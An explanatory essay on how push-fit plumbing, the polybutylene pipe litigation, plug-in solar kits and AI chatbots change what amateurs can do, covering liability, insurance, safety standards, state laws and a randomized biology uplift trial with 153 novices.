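Plastic pipe made water plumbing easier to fit, much as flexible steel tubing did for gas. To solder copper pipe, a plumber cleans the ends, brushes on flux, pushes them into a fitting and heats it with a torch until solder melts into the gap. Any water left in the pipe can keep the copper too cool for the solder to flow, and the flame may be inches from a wooden stud. A householder with no practice at soldering had good reason to call a plumber.

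### Joints without a flame

Crimping pipes together removed the need for a flame but still required a special tool. The California appeal judge Kremer (1998) describes in *Gawara v. United States Brass Corp* how plumbers joined polybutylene, a flexible plastic pipe that spread from the late 1970s. They put a plastic fitting between two pipes, placed a metal ring over the connection and squeezed the ring with a large crimping tool. Plumbers now use a different plastic, cross-linked polyethylene (PEX), often with similar rings.

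Push-fit connectors also removed the need for a tool to make the joint. The householder cuts the pipe square, smooths the end and pushes it into the connector up to a marked depth. Steel teeth grip the pipe and a rubber ring seals it. Many connectors accept both copper and plastic, so someone with a pipe cutter can replace a burst length of pipe, cap an unused branch or fit a new shut-off valve within minutes.

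Easy-fit pipe makes the job easier, but a mistake can do as much damage as before. A pipe that isn't pushed in as far as the mark may hold at first and slip out months later, and a rough pipe end can cut the rubber sealing ring. An ordinary connector also can't shut off the water when it fails, the way an RCD cuts off the current when it detects a fault.

### Approval, permits and licences

To approve a product, American plumbing codes generally require it to meet a published standard. The standard for push-fit connectors, ASSE's *Performance Requirements for Push-Fit Fittings* (2025), covers hot and cold drinking water, heating and fire protection. Meeting the standard does not make a connector legal everywhere. An earlier edition, ASSE's *Push-Fit Fittings* (2015), includes a notice that compliance "does not imply acceptance by any code body".

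A listing can show that a product meets both the standard and the codes. ICC-ES's *PMG 1033*, for example, lists products from the manufacturer Reliance Worldwide as complying with the push-fit standard and with every edition of the two main American model plumbing codes from 2009 to 2024. Each state or city decides which code to adopt.

Permit rules depend on the job, however easy the connector is to use. Under the International Plumbing Code, one of those two model codes, a householder may clear a blockage or repair a leak without a permit, but not if the repair involves replacing or rearranging pipes or valves. Read strictly, the code requires a permit for many jobs that push-fit connectors have made easy, though local rules are often looser. Moving a bathroom or running a new drain normally needs a permit and an inspection. Many American cities, including New Berlin, let owners do this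 work in their own homes but require a licence to do it for somebody else. Britain has no compulsory licence for ordinary water plumbing, while Australian states reserve most of it for licensed plumbers.

### Polybutylene

Polybutylene pipe failed on a huge scale despite having code approval. Shell Oil acquired a polybutylene plant in 1977 and became the only American supplier of the resin. It sold pellets to manufacturers such as U.S. Brass, which made them into pipe for a plumbing system called Qest. U.S. Brass moulded the fittings from acetal, another plastic, supplied by Hoechst Celanese.

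Shell lobbied local building officials and published a magazine to promote the pipe. San Diego's building department approved it in 1978, before the city had adopted a plumbing code that allowed it. The city of Los Angeles never approved it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shell, Hoechst Agree to Create Fund to Repair Pipes in Landmark Case*. The Virginian-Pilot reported that by the 1990s as many as six million American homes, including apartments and mobile homes, had polybutylene plumbing.

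One San Diego development, Briarwood Pointe, shows why builders chose polybutylene. The plumbing contractor had bid for the job using copper and preferred it, but the developer insisted on polybutylene, which saved $300 or $400 a house. The contractor finished the plumbing by January 1983. The first leak appeared within a year, and eventually 30 of the 41 homes had leaks.

### Material, fittings or workmanship?

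Celanese began studying corrosion in the fittings in 1978, according to *Nobl Park, LLC of Vancouver v. Shell Oil Co* (Washington Court of Appeals, 2004). In 1981 it recommended a limit of one part per million of chlorine for this plumbing. In 1983 Shell blamed leaks in Texas apartments on poor installation in a marketing report. In 1993 Shell recommended against using the pipe with water containing more than two parts per million of free chlorine. American drinking-water rules now allow up to four.

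In the Ontario case *Gariepy v. Shell Oil Co*, the judge, Nordheimer (2002), reviewed evidence from experts on both sides. The homeowners' chemist, Stivala, said that oxygen and chlorine in tap water attacked both the pipe and the acetal fittings. Shell's expert, Wiles, replied that the resin contained antioxidants and that oxidation had almost never gone far enough to make a pipe fail early. He blamed most of the leaks he had seen on other causes, such as kinks, punctures, sunlight or manufacturing faults. Celanese's expert said its acetal worked well in other products constantly exposed to chlorinated water.

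These causes can also combine. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Material Failures of Plastic Plumbing Fixtures and Piping* explains that plastic can crack where someone notched it during installation, and that even a little chlorine can speed up the damage. The paper also describes another theory, that failures result from the high force needed to crimp the joints.

The materials were probably the main cause of the failures. Celanese had identified the chemical problem in its own research, and plumbing installed by many different plumbers failed in many states. Bad crimps caused some leaks, but that doesn't fully excuse the makers. They promoted the system as easy to install, while the Briarwood homeowners presented evidence that plumbers had trouble telling whether a crimp met the precise specification. If trained plumbers couldn't easily check the joints, the joints were poorly designed,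 even if a perfect one would hold.

Estimates of how often the plumbing failed vary widely. U.S. Brass estimated in 1993 that 4.6% of its systems had failed, according to the Illinois Supreme Court. Chudnovsky, another expert for the homeowners in Ontario, had seen rates above 10% or 15% in the cases he studied, but people usually call in an expert after pipes have leaked. At Briarwood, where the homes shared a builder, a plumbing contractor and a water supply, the rate was 73%.

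### The Cox settlement

In September 1993, homeowners filed a national class action in Houston against Shell, Celanese and DuPont, another acetal supplier. The companies agreed the next year to pay $750 million, but a Houston judge rejected the deal, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Shell and Celanese then reached a new settlement, funded with $950 million, in a Tennessee case, *Cox v. Shell Oil*. A judge approved it in November 1995. DuPont settled separately in Alabama. None of the companies admitted liability.

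*Cox* covered polybutylene plumbing installed between 1 January 1978 and 31 July 1995. Owners who qualified got new plumbing and repairs free, or their money back if they had already paid. Shell and Celanese could stop paying once they had spent the $950 million, but any owner who had received nothing would then keep the right to sue. The companies chose to keep paying beyond that amount.

They eventually spent $1.14 billion on more than 320,000 homes, according to Caddell and Bryant's *One (Really) Good Class Action*. Caddell was the homeowners' lead lawyer and Bryant chaired the group that helped bring the case, so they had reason to praise the result, but the terms were generous. They say 92% of the money went to relief for homeowners, which works out at about $3,300 a home. They also say legal costs had taken more than half the money in earlier lawsuits.

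The settlement's main advantage was that homeowners didn't have to prove in court what had caused each leak. In Ontario, Nordheimer refused to let a similar case proceed as a class action because, even if the plastic was defective, someone would still have to inspect every house to rule out a nail, a rodent or a bad joint.

The settlement also had time limits. The leak had to happen within a set number of years after installation, and owners had to claim by 1 May 2009 (Marlin, *Pipe-settlement deadline is near*). Later plastics have had problems too. The manufacturer NIBCO settled a lawsuit over its PEX pipe and fittings with a $43.5 million fund, according to Berger Montague's *NIBCO PEX Tubing and Component Parts Lawsuit*.

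### Defects, misuse and negligence

American law distinguishes between manufacturing, design and warning defects. A pipe has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, for example because a factory fault left its wall too thin. The maker is normally liable for the resulting harm even if it took reasonable care, a rule called strict liability.

A design defect affects every unit. The homeowners' main complaint about polybutylene was a design defect: they argued that chlorine would damage even a perfectly made pipe. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a danger. Shell warned the companies that bought its resin about chlorine, but families already living with the pipe had no reason to see those warnings. For both kinds of defect, many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have done better.

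Makers also have to consider foreseeable misuse. Anyone selling push-fit connectors to the public should expect that some customers won't push the pipe in far enough. An instruction to mark the pipe helps, but a court might still find the design defective if a cheap window in the connector would have let the customer see the mistake.

It is harder to decide how far responsibility extends up the supply chain. In *Bay Summit Community Assn. v. Shell Oil Co* (1996), homeowners blamed the acetal fittings, which Shell didn't make. The California Court of Appeal said Shell could still be strictly liable because it played a large role in marketing the whole system, but overturned the verdict because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

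An installer who fails to take reasonable care may be liable for negligence, and being an amateur is not a complete defence. In *Wells v Cooper*, an English case from 1958, a visitor was hurt when a door handle that the householder had fitted came off. The Court of Appeal judged the householder by the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter doing that small job, not by his own ability or by the standard of a professional working under contract. He had met that standard, so he did not have to pay.

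Several parties can share the fault for a leak. The Briarwood jury assigned 60% to U.S. Brass, 26% to Shell, 12% to Celanese and 1% to a company that sold fittings, leaving 1% for everyone else, including the plumber. Kremer's court later overturned much of the judgment, including every award to owners whose pipes had not yet leaked.

### A flooded flat

Suppose the owner of an upstairs flat in an American city installs a push-fit connector under the bathroom sink but doesn't push the pipe all the way in. The joint comes apart while nobody is home. Water does $30,000 of damage to the flat below and $10,000 to the owner's flat.

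A jury decides that the owner is 70% at fault for the bad joint and the maker 30%, because the connector should have shown whether the pipe was fully in. The neighbour did nothing wrong. The owner's insurance covers damage to other people's property in full and, after a $1,000 deductible, damage to the owner's flat.

The maker owes the neighbour 30% of $30,000, or $9,000, and the owner's insurer pays the other $21,000. For the damage upstairs, the insurer first pays the owner $9,000. It can then take over the owner's claim against the maker, which is reduced by the owner's share of the fault:

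Claim against the maker = loss × (1 − owner's share of fault) = $10,000 × (1 − 0.7) = $3,000

If the insurer keeps all of that $3,000, the final division is as follows.

| Damage | Owner pays | Owner's insurer pays | Maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat below ($30,000) | $0 | $21,000 | $9,000 |
| Owner's flat ($10,000) | $1,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Total ($40,000) | $1,000 | $27,000 | $12,000 |

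State law can change these figures. Many states don't let a person who was mostly at fault recover anything. Under that rule, the insurer would pay $30,000 in total and the maker $9,000. If the maker were bankrupt, some states would require the owner's side to pay the neighbour's whole loss, while others would leave $9,000 of that loss unpaid. An owner with no insurance would bear $28,000 of the loss in the table.

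### Does unpermitted work void the insurance?

Doing work without a permit does not generally void a home insurance policy, though contractors and websites often warn that it does. The widely used American HO-3 policy form has no exclusion for such work. It excludes the cost of faulty workmanship but generally covers damage that follows from it, unless another exclusion applies. If a badly fitted joint leaks, the insurer might therefore refuse to pay for a new joint but still pay for the ruined floor.

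However, insurers can write stricter terms, and many policies exclude leaks that continue for weeks or months. An insurer may also reject a claim if the owner deliberately hid or lied about something important, such as a new bathroom the insurer had asked about. In Britain, a 2012 law lets an insurer reduce a payment if the customer's careless wrong answer led to a lower premium. A customer who paid £300 but should have paid £400 would receive 75% of the claim. Insurers can also raise the premium or decline to renew the policy.

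House sales provide another check. Many American states require sellers to disclose known defects, and disclosure forms often include a question about work done without permits. But sellers can't disclose what they don't know, and inspectors can miss things. ThinkGlink's *Seller Disclosure Includes Pipes That May Cause Water Damage* (2001) answers a buyer who learned from a plumber, ten months after the purchase, that the home had polybutylene pipes, although a paid inspector had looked at the house. In England, sellers without the right paperwork often buy the purchaser an indemnity policy. It typically covers the cost of council enforcement but not the repair of bad work, so the sale can go ahead without anybody checking the pipes.

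### When nobody can pay

Liability works best when harm appears quickly and the person responsible can afford to pay for it. Chudnovsky said the polybutylene pipe he had studied normally failed after 12 to 18 years. Tennessee generally bars product claims after ten years, and Day on Torts' *Products Liability Statute of Repose Bars Claim* describes how that limit defeated a claim over a water heater. Under a similar limit, many owners would lose the right to sue before their pipes leaked.

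The company most at fault may also run out of money. U.S. Brass filed for bankruptcy in May 1994. About 30,000 claims were pending that spring, and one of its lawyers put the alleged liabilities at over $1 billion, according to the Illinois Appellate Court's *Travelers Insurance v. Eljer Manufacturing, Inc* (1999). Homeowners were fortunate that Shell and Celanese were large enough to pay for new plumbing.

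U.S. Brass's insurers disputed which years' policies applied. In *Eljer Manufacturing, Incorporated v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company*, Posner (1992) compared the hidden defect to a time bomb and concluded that the damage occurred when plumbers installed the system. That put most claims in years when the company was insured. The Illinois Supreme Court later rejected this reading for policies issued after 1981, which it said required physical damage, such as from a leak. On that view, a company that was insured throughout the years it sold a product could still be uncovered if its insurance ended before the product failed.

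### Backflow

A burst joint mostly harms the building it is in, but a bad connection can also contaminate a shared water supply. Mains pressure normally pushes water towards the tap. If a main breaks or firefighters draw heavily on a hydrant, the pressure can fall below that of the surrounding air, which then pushes water back into the pipes. A hose left in a bucket of weedkiller can act like a drinking straw. Atmospheric pressure can raise water by as much as

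h = P ÷ (ρg) = 101,000 ÷ (1,000 × 9.8) ≈ 10 metres

where P is the pressure in pascals, ρ the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. Backflow can also happen when a pump or boiler pushes water out of a building at more than mains pressure.

In 1933 faulty plumbing in two Chicago hotels let sewage contaminate the drinking water. The resulting outbreak of amoebic dysentery killed about 100 people. Many guests fell ill only after going home to other cities, which made the source harder to find.

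Liability gives an amateur too little reason to prevent an accident like this. The expected cost to the person who made the connection is roughly

Expected cost = p × d × min(L, A)

where p is the chance of an accident, d the chance that someone traces it, L the total loss and A the most that the person and their insurer can pay. Suppose p is one in 10,000, d is one in five, L is $50 million and A is $500,000. The expected loss to the public is $5,000, but the expected cost to the householder and insurer is only $10. A $200 safety device would be well worth buying for the public's sake, but the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't persuade the householder to buy it.

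Plumbing codes therefore require protection in advance. A tap that ends above the sink's rim leaves an air gap that dirty water can't cross, and a vacuum breaker on an outdoor tap lets in air before the hose can siphon anything back. Riskier connections, such as some irrigation systems, need a more complex valve, which a qualified tester typically has to check every year. Water companies can often disconnect a property that lacks the required protection, even if nobody has been harmed.

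## Plug-in solar panels

A plug-in solar panel feeds electricity into a home's wiring through a socket meant to supply appliances. A kit has one to four panels, a small inverter that converts their direct current to mains alternating current, and a cord with an ordinary plug. The owner hangs the panels on a balcony railing or stands them on a patio and plugs them in. Appliances in the home use the power first, and any surplus flows out to the grid.

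An American kit with an output of 800 watts costs about $1,100 to $2,000 and supplies 11% to 22% of an average apartment's electricity, according to *Plug-In Solar Panels* (2026), a guide from the seller Solar.com. A rooftop system needs a licensed installer, permits and an agreement with the electricity company. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that together these can double the system's price. A plug-in kit is cheap partly because no electrician or inspector comes to the house. But it is still a generator, and Ken Boyce, an engineer at the testing company UL Solutions, calls the kits "tiny power plants" in an interview for *US plug-in solar* (Ojha, 2026).

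### An overload that the breaker doesn't detect

A circuit breaker protects the cable in the wall by responding to the current that passes through the breaker. This works as long as all the current on the circuit comes from the mains. A solar kit adds current further along, as UL Solutions told Vermont legislators in Housewright (2026), in *UL Solutions Oral Statement*. The most that a stretch of cable can then carry without tripping the breaker is

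Cable current = breaker rating + current from the solar kit

Suppose an American circuit has a breaker and cable both rated at 15 amperes. A 1,200-watt kit, the largest that most state laws allow, supplies 10 amperes at 120 volts. The owner plugs it into the socket nearest the breaker. Further along the circuit, someone runs a portable air conditioner and an air fryer that draw 12.5 amperes each, or 25 in total. Without the kit, all 25 amperes would pass through the breaker and trip it. With the kit, the breaker carries only 15 amperes and stays on, while the cable between the kit and the appliances carries 25.

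Heating rises with the square of the current, so that stretch of cable produces (25 ÷ 15)² ≈ 2.8 times as much heat as it would at its rated current. Cable has some safety margin, and a short overload would probably do no harm, but nothing on the circuit would stop a long overload.

The danger depends on where the owner plugs in the kit. If the kit were at the far end of the circuit, beyond both appliances, it would feed them from the other side, and no part of the cable would carry more than 15 amperes. But the owner can't tell the order of the sockets by looking at them.

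It also depends on the mains voltage, because a kit of the same power supplies more current at a lower voltage. The table assumes a 15-ampere breaker in the United States and a 16-ampere one in Germany, both common sizes for household circuits.

| Kit | Current it adds | Most the cable could carry | Share of the breaker's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 watts, United States (120 volts) | 10 A | 25 A | 167% |
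| 800 watts, United States | 6.7 A | 21.7 A | 144% |
| 420 watts, United States | 3.5 A | 18.5 A | 123% |
| 800 watts, Germany (230 volts) | 3.5 A | 19.5 A | 122% |

Electricians disagree about how often a kit would reach full output. In *Plug in solar and GFIs*, a thread on an electricians' forum, one participant expected an 800-watt inverter to peak at only 600 to 700 watts, and not for long. Another replied that an inverter with enough well-placed panels can hold full output for several hours on a clear summer day. Safety rules have to allow for these long spells at full output. In Britain, an owner can legally connect up to 2,000 watts of panels to an 800-watt inverter, which makes them more likely.

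### Live pins and automatic shut-off

Plug-in solar panels keep generating power while light falls on them, even after someone unplugs them. UL Solutions' *Safety Considerations for Plug-In Photovoltaic (PIPV) Systems* warns that the exposed pins of the plug could then give the owner a shock. A lamp's pins go dead when it is unplugged because its power comes from the wall. Nobody had evaluated ordinary solar inverters for this danger, since an electrician wires them in permanently.

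The inverter should prevent the shock by shutting itself off. It monitors the voltage and frequency of the mains and stops producing power if it detects that the mains has gone. Engineers call this anti-islanding, because it prevents one house from remaining live in a dead network. It was originally meant to protect people repairing power lines. In *Safety of Plug in Solar*, a defence of the kits on the Vermont legislature's website, Schrock (2026) says that American solar equipment has had to include it for more than 25 years, and that it protects the owner in a similar way, since unplugging the kit also cuts it off from the mains.

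That is true, but the inverter must react faster to protect the owner. A repair crew takes some time to reach a fallen line, whereas someone pulling out the plug may touch the pins almost at once. Britain's technical rules, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plug-in Solar Device Interim Product Specification* (2026), therefore set a separate limit for the plug, requiring the voltage on its pins to fall below 34 volts within 100 milliseconds. The kit also needs a backup in case the inverter fails to shut off. This could be a cover that keeps fingers off the pins until the power is off, or an independent switch that disconnects them within two seconds.

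### Protective devices meant for one direction

A GFCI cuts the power when the outgoing and returning currents differ, but it is designed for power arriving from the mains. According to Housewright's statement, current from a solar kit can damage a GFCI, making it trip slowly during a fault or not at all. The socket may still supply power, so the owner has no reason to suspect that the protection is gone. The problem is worst outdoors, where people most need a GFCI and usually put the panels.

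An inverter can also leak a little direct current, which can make some British RCDs less sensitive. The British specification limits this leak to 5 milliamperes. Electrical Safety First's *Electrical Safety Advice for Solar Panels* still advises households with "Type AC" RCDs, which can detect only alternating leakage, to replace them before using a kit. It recommends at least a "Type A" device that works with current in both directions.

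UL Solutions proposes several ways to reduce all three hazards. A kit could have its own circuit and a plug that fits only that circuit's socket, or it could monitor the circuit and reduce its output when the load is high. GFCIs designed for current in both directions would keep the shock protection working. Most of these remedies change the house as well as the kit, which makes plugging in less convenient.

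### Germany: millions of kits before a product standard

Germans began using plug-in solar panels in the 2010s, before the law clearly allowed them, according to pv magazine's *Ensuring safety of plug-in solar*. The panels have been legal since 2019, but few people bought them at first. *Amendments to ESQCR 2002 and PSSR 1994* (2026), in which Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero considered whether to follow Germany, describes the steps that followed.

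In January 2023 Germany removed value-added tax from plug-in solar kits, when electricity was expensive and panels were getting cheaper. In May 2024 it raised the power cap from 600 to 800 watts and simplified registration. That October it made it harder for landlords and owners' associations to refuse permission. A product standard for complete kits took effect only in December 2025, and in March 2026 a further rule clarified the simple route to a grid connection.

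The share of households with a registered kit rose from about 0.9% at the end of 2023 to 3% at the end of 2025. WYSU reported more than 1.2 million registered kits in March 2026. The German Environment Agency estimated that just under 3 million kits were in use at the end of 2024, when the official register listed about 0.8 million, or about 27% of them. *Plug-in-Solar for UK*, from the campaign group balkon.solar, gives a higher estimate of 4 million in use.

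So Germany, too, let people use the kits before it had a standard for them. The power cap, the general rules for inverters and the 230-volt supply already limited the danger.

The German register counts kits rather than shocks or fires, so it can't show how safe they are. Even a perfect record would leave some doubt. If N kits run for a year without a death, the true death rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below

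3 ÷ N

For 3 million kits, that would mean fewer than one death a year per million. This would be reassuring about shocks but weaker evidence about fires, because cable can overheat for years before it fails, and investigators may not connect a fire inside a wall with a panel on the balcony.

Other countries should also be careful about relying on Germany's experience. *More clarity needed to address potential plug-in solar panel safety concerns* (2026), by the charity Electrical Safety First, points out that German homes have a different wiring system and commonly use a type of RCD that the panels are less likely to impair. German guidance also recommends that an electrician assess the installation.

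### Ten American laws

Utah passed the first American law on plug-in solar panels, H.B. 340, in March 2025. *Safety Considerations for Plug-In Photovoltaic Equipment and Systems* (Housewright, 2026), a letter from UL Solutions to a Vermont legislator, describes its terms. The owner of a kit needs no approval from the electricity company and pays it no fee. To qualify, the kit must produce no more than 1,200 watts, plug into a standard 120-volt socket, meet the National Electrical Code and have a certificate from UL or an equivalent laboratory.

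Legislators elsewhere had introduced about 30 similar bills by March 2026. New Jersey's governor had signed one by early September (Casey, 2026, *New Jersey passes law permitting balcony solar*). California became the tenth state with such a law at the end of that month (Dent, 2026, *Balcony solar installations will soon be legal in America's most populous state*). New York's legislature has also passed a bill, but the governor had not signed it by 19 November, when 16 mayors asked her to sign it (readMedia, 2026, *16 Mayors Including Syracuse & Rochester Urge Governor Hochul to Sign SUNNY Act*).

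The comparison below comes from *Plug-In Solar Panels*, whose publisher checked each law in October 2026.

| State | In force from | Limit in watts | Notice to the electricity company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | 1,200 | None listed |
| Maryland | July 2026 | 1,200 | Before installation |
| Vermont | July 2026 | 1,200 | None listed |
| Maine | July 2026 | 420, or 1,200 with an electrician | Within 30 days if over 420 watts |
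| Colorado | August 2026 | 1,920 | If the company asks |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | 1,200 | None listed |
| Virginia | January 2027 | 1,200 | Before installation |
| New Hampshire | January 2027 | 1,200 | If the company asks |
| California | January 2027 | 1,200 | If the company asks |
| New Jersey | March 2027 | 1,200 | None listed |

All ten laws require certification by a recognised laboratory, but they differ on what the certification must cover. Maine, Vermont and New Jersey require certification to UL 3700, the American standard for plug-in solar, or an equivalent. California requires a certificate for the complete system, not just the inverter, but doesn't name a standard.

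Maine's law lets a householder plug in up to 420 watts without help, but requires a licensed electrician and a dedicated outlet for larger kits of up to 1,200 watts. A 420-watt kit adds 3.5 amperes to a circuit, which produces almost the same relative overload as an 800-watt kit in Germany. A larger kit can't cause this overload if its dedicated outlet also has its own circuit, because it then shares no cable with appliances.

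Maryland sets a similar threshold at 391 watts. According to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Balcony Solar*, kits below it are exempt from any certification terms that would require changes to the building's wiring.

Maine's rule is the most sensible of the ten because it requires an electrician only for kits powerful enough to need one. Colorado's limit is harder to defend because a 1,920-watt kit supplies 16 amperes, which by itself exceeds the rating of a 15-ampere circuit.

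### Laws in force before any kit qualified

When Utah passed its law, the United States had no standard for plug-in solar, so no laboratory could issue the certificate the law required. Building Design+Construction's *Balcony solar has proven wildly popular in Germany, but U.S. isn't ready* said Utah residents would have to wait. The law came into force in May 2025. That December, UL Solutions published UL 3700 as an "outline of investigation", which the company writes itself before going through the usual process of agreeing a standard with outside experts. The company began certifying products in January 2026.

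The first inverter that met the standard went on sale in July 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *The first UL 3700-compliant plug-in solar microinverter is now available*), more than 14 months after Utah's law took effect.

In late August an analysis for California's legislature found that no complete plug-in system on the market had a certificate. Bright Saver, a nonprofit that sells kits, told pv magazine the same was true in Maine and Vermont, where the panels, cables and mounting must meet the standard as well as the inverter. Both states' laws were already in force.

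In October four brands were offering kits in their own American online stores without waiting for certification. That month *Are plug-in solar panels legal?* (Moritz, 2026) found confusion in Connecticut, where the law had taken effect on 1 October. Residents could install some kits without telling their electricity company, but the state's safety codes hadn't been updated to match, and anyone could buy panels online. It is hard to know how many uncertified kits Americans are using, because several states don't ask owners to register them.

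The laws contribute to this by making certification mainly a condition of the owner's exemption from the electricity company's approval process, not a condition of sale. California, for example, won't ban the sale of kits that don't meet its requirements until 2030. Before then, a customer who buys an uncertified kit may break the connection rules without realising it, while the seller faces no penalty under the new law. New York City's rule on electric bicycles is better in this respect because it makes sellers responsible.

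The kit's certification also doesn't cover the house's wiring. UL 3700 applies only where every socket, GFCI and breaker on the circuit is listed for current in both directions, according to the scope published by ANSI, the American standards institute. Many existing homes probably don't meet that condition. The standard can require extra work by an electrician, according to the California analysis, so some owners may have to hire one before they can plug in a certified kit.

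Passing the law first did help bring about a safety standard. The Network for Public Health Law's *Plug in solar panels can expand access to affordable renewable energy* argues that Utah's law prompted action on safety, and UL Solutions confirms that it developed the standard partly in response. But Utah could have created the same demand for a standard by passing the law and delaying its start until a laboratory had certified a complete kit.

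### How much oversight the kits need

Most American electricity companies want plug-in kits to go through the same connection agreements as rooftop systems. By March 2026, they had persuaded lawmakers in five states by raising safety objections. The companies have a commercial interest because homes with panels buy less electricity, but they are also responsible for the safety of the people who repair the lines.

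Supporters of the kits have a good answer on the danger to repair crews, which is that a certified solar inverter turns itself off during a power cut. Smith and Arthur (2026), in *Disproportionate Regulation of Residential Plug-In Solar*, a paper from a clean-energy campaign group, compare the panels with portable petrol and diesel generators, which can keep running during a power cut, when people use them. They say the authorities regulate these generators less strictly than the panels.

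That comparison doesn't cover overloaded cables or damaged GFCIs inside the home, and on those risks UL Solutions has the stronger case. The company earns money from certification, so it gains when states require it, but anyone can check its overload arithmetic. The IET, the British engineers' institution, similarly supports the panels only within a "tightly defined framework", with one 800-watt unit per home and upgrades to the existing protection where necessary. The consumer group Which?, in its *Consultation Response* (2026), also cited significant safety concerns and urged the British government to do more work on safeguards before the kits went on sale.

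Electrical Safety First goes further and recommends that a registered electrician assess the wiring before anyone buys a kit. The assessment would find old RCDs and worn sockets, which a product standard can't fix, but it would also use up much of the saving. The UK government's *Households can save as plug in solar panels come to market* puts that saving at up to £110 a year, and in 2012 the government expected a much simpler check of an amateur's wiring to cost about £150. Most buyers would probably skip the assessment if it were voluntary. A compulsory one makes more sense for old wiring and large kits than for every home.

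### What Britain uses instead of a licence

Plug-in solar became legal in Great Britain on 27 August 2026, but Northern Ireland would need to change its own rules to allow it. A householder may install a kit without an electrician, a permit or an inspection, as long as the job doesn't involve other electrical work, such as fitting an outdoor socket. Britain relies instead on a power cap, built-in protection, product approval and registration.

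Kits are limited to 800 watts and 3.5 amperes, with one kit per home. British sockets are usually on a ring circuit with a 32-ampere breaker, so a kit adds only about 11% to the current that the breaker allows. The plug also contains a fuse of no more than 5 amperes, which limits the damage if the inverter fails to control its output. These limits protect even careless owners, which a licence for installers can't do. The limit of one kit per home is the weak point, because a second kit will fit another socket just as easily.

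The government had some evidence for the cap and the built-in protection before it changed the law. It paid the consultancy behind Arceio's *Plug-in PV Systems in the United Kingdom* (2026) to test representative kits with a laboratory and simulate British household circuits, including ones with faults. According to the summary in the UK government's *Plug-in solar electrical safety study* (2026), the protective devices worked, and the tests found no lasting unsafe voltage or unacceptable heating. However, some kits limited their power output better than others, and the cap depends on this limiting. The specification therefore requires makers to test each design at three supply voltages and show that its current stays within 3.5 amperes.

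Laboratory tests can't show what happens after years of rain on a balcony, or in a house with wiring unlike the simulated circuits. The specification deals with some of this by requiring weatherproof parts and banning kits from timber balconies and several kinds of cladding. It also says a mounting system should "minimise reliance on user behaviour to ensure safety". But the owner still has to choose a suitable wall, identify the right circuit and avoid extension leads.

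Product approval in Britain applies to sellers as well as owners. A maker must put each model on a national register before selling it, and the kit must meet the specification. Manufacturers had a head start because the British rules closely follow the German standard. The steps also came in a better order than in Utah. The tests were published in June and the final specification in July, before use became legal in August.

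Enforcement is less certain. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plug-in solar* reports that more than 85% of respondents to its consultation agreed with the specification, but a minority worried about unsafe kits from online marketplaces. Electrical Safety First tells buyers to avoid third-party sellers on those sites because the sites aren't legally responsible for the safety of products sold there, but someone looking for the cheapest kit is unlikely to have read that advice.

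Owners must also register their kit within 28 days, using an online form that should take five to ten minutes. This is much easier than notifying a council about new wiring, and nobody comes to check the kit. Registration is mainly meant to help electricity networks plan, but a list of addresses and models could also help a manufacturer recall a dangerous product, which was difficult with the flexible gas pipe hidden in American walls. If British owners register at the rate that Germans had by the end of 2024, though, the list would cover only about a quarter of the kits.

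## How much AI helps amateurs in biology, hacking and home repair

A plug-in solar kit clearly lets a householder do more, because it replaces an electrician. The effect of a chatbot is harder to see, because its user might have found the same advice with a search engine, or might get good advice and still fail to carry it out.

Researchers try to separate these possibilities with an uplift trial. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use AI and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the judges don't know who had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be more determined or better with computers, which would make the chatbot look more useful than it is.

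Much of this research is about biology, because governments and AI companies fear that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resembled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a relatively safe virus that can't reproduce by itself.

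Participants knew what they had to achieve but had to work out how, including which materials to pick from a list that contained irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous questions. The 76 people in the internet group had search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them.

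The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The uplift ratio was therefore

U = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

The ratio is below 1, which would mean that AI made people slightly worse at the task, but so few people finished that the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The P-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four.

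The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, according to Active Site's summary of the trial.

| Share of participants who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
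| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task. That difference was significant (P = 0.025), but the researchers made many comparisons, and one could easily be significant by chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. This suggests a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to complete the early steps to reach the later ones.

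The headline result depended on so few people that it could have reversed if one or two unusually capable participants had been in the other group. If success at each core task had been independent of success at the others, about 1.2% of the internet group and 2.0% of the AI group would have completed all three. The real figures were several times higher because people who succeeded at one hard task tended to succeed at the others too.

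Almost everyone had expected novices to do better. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey's forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

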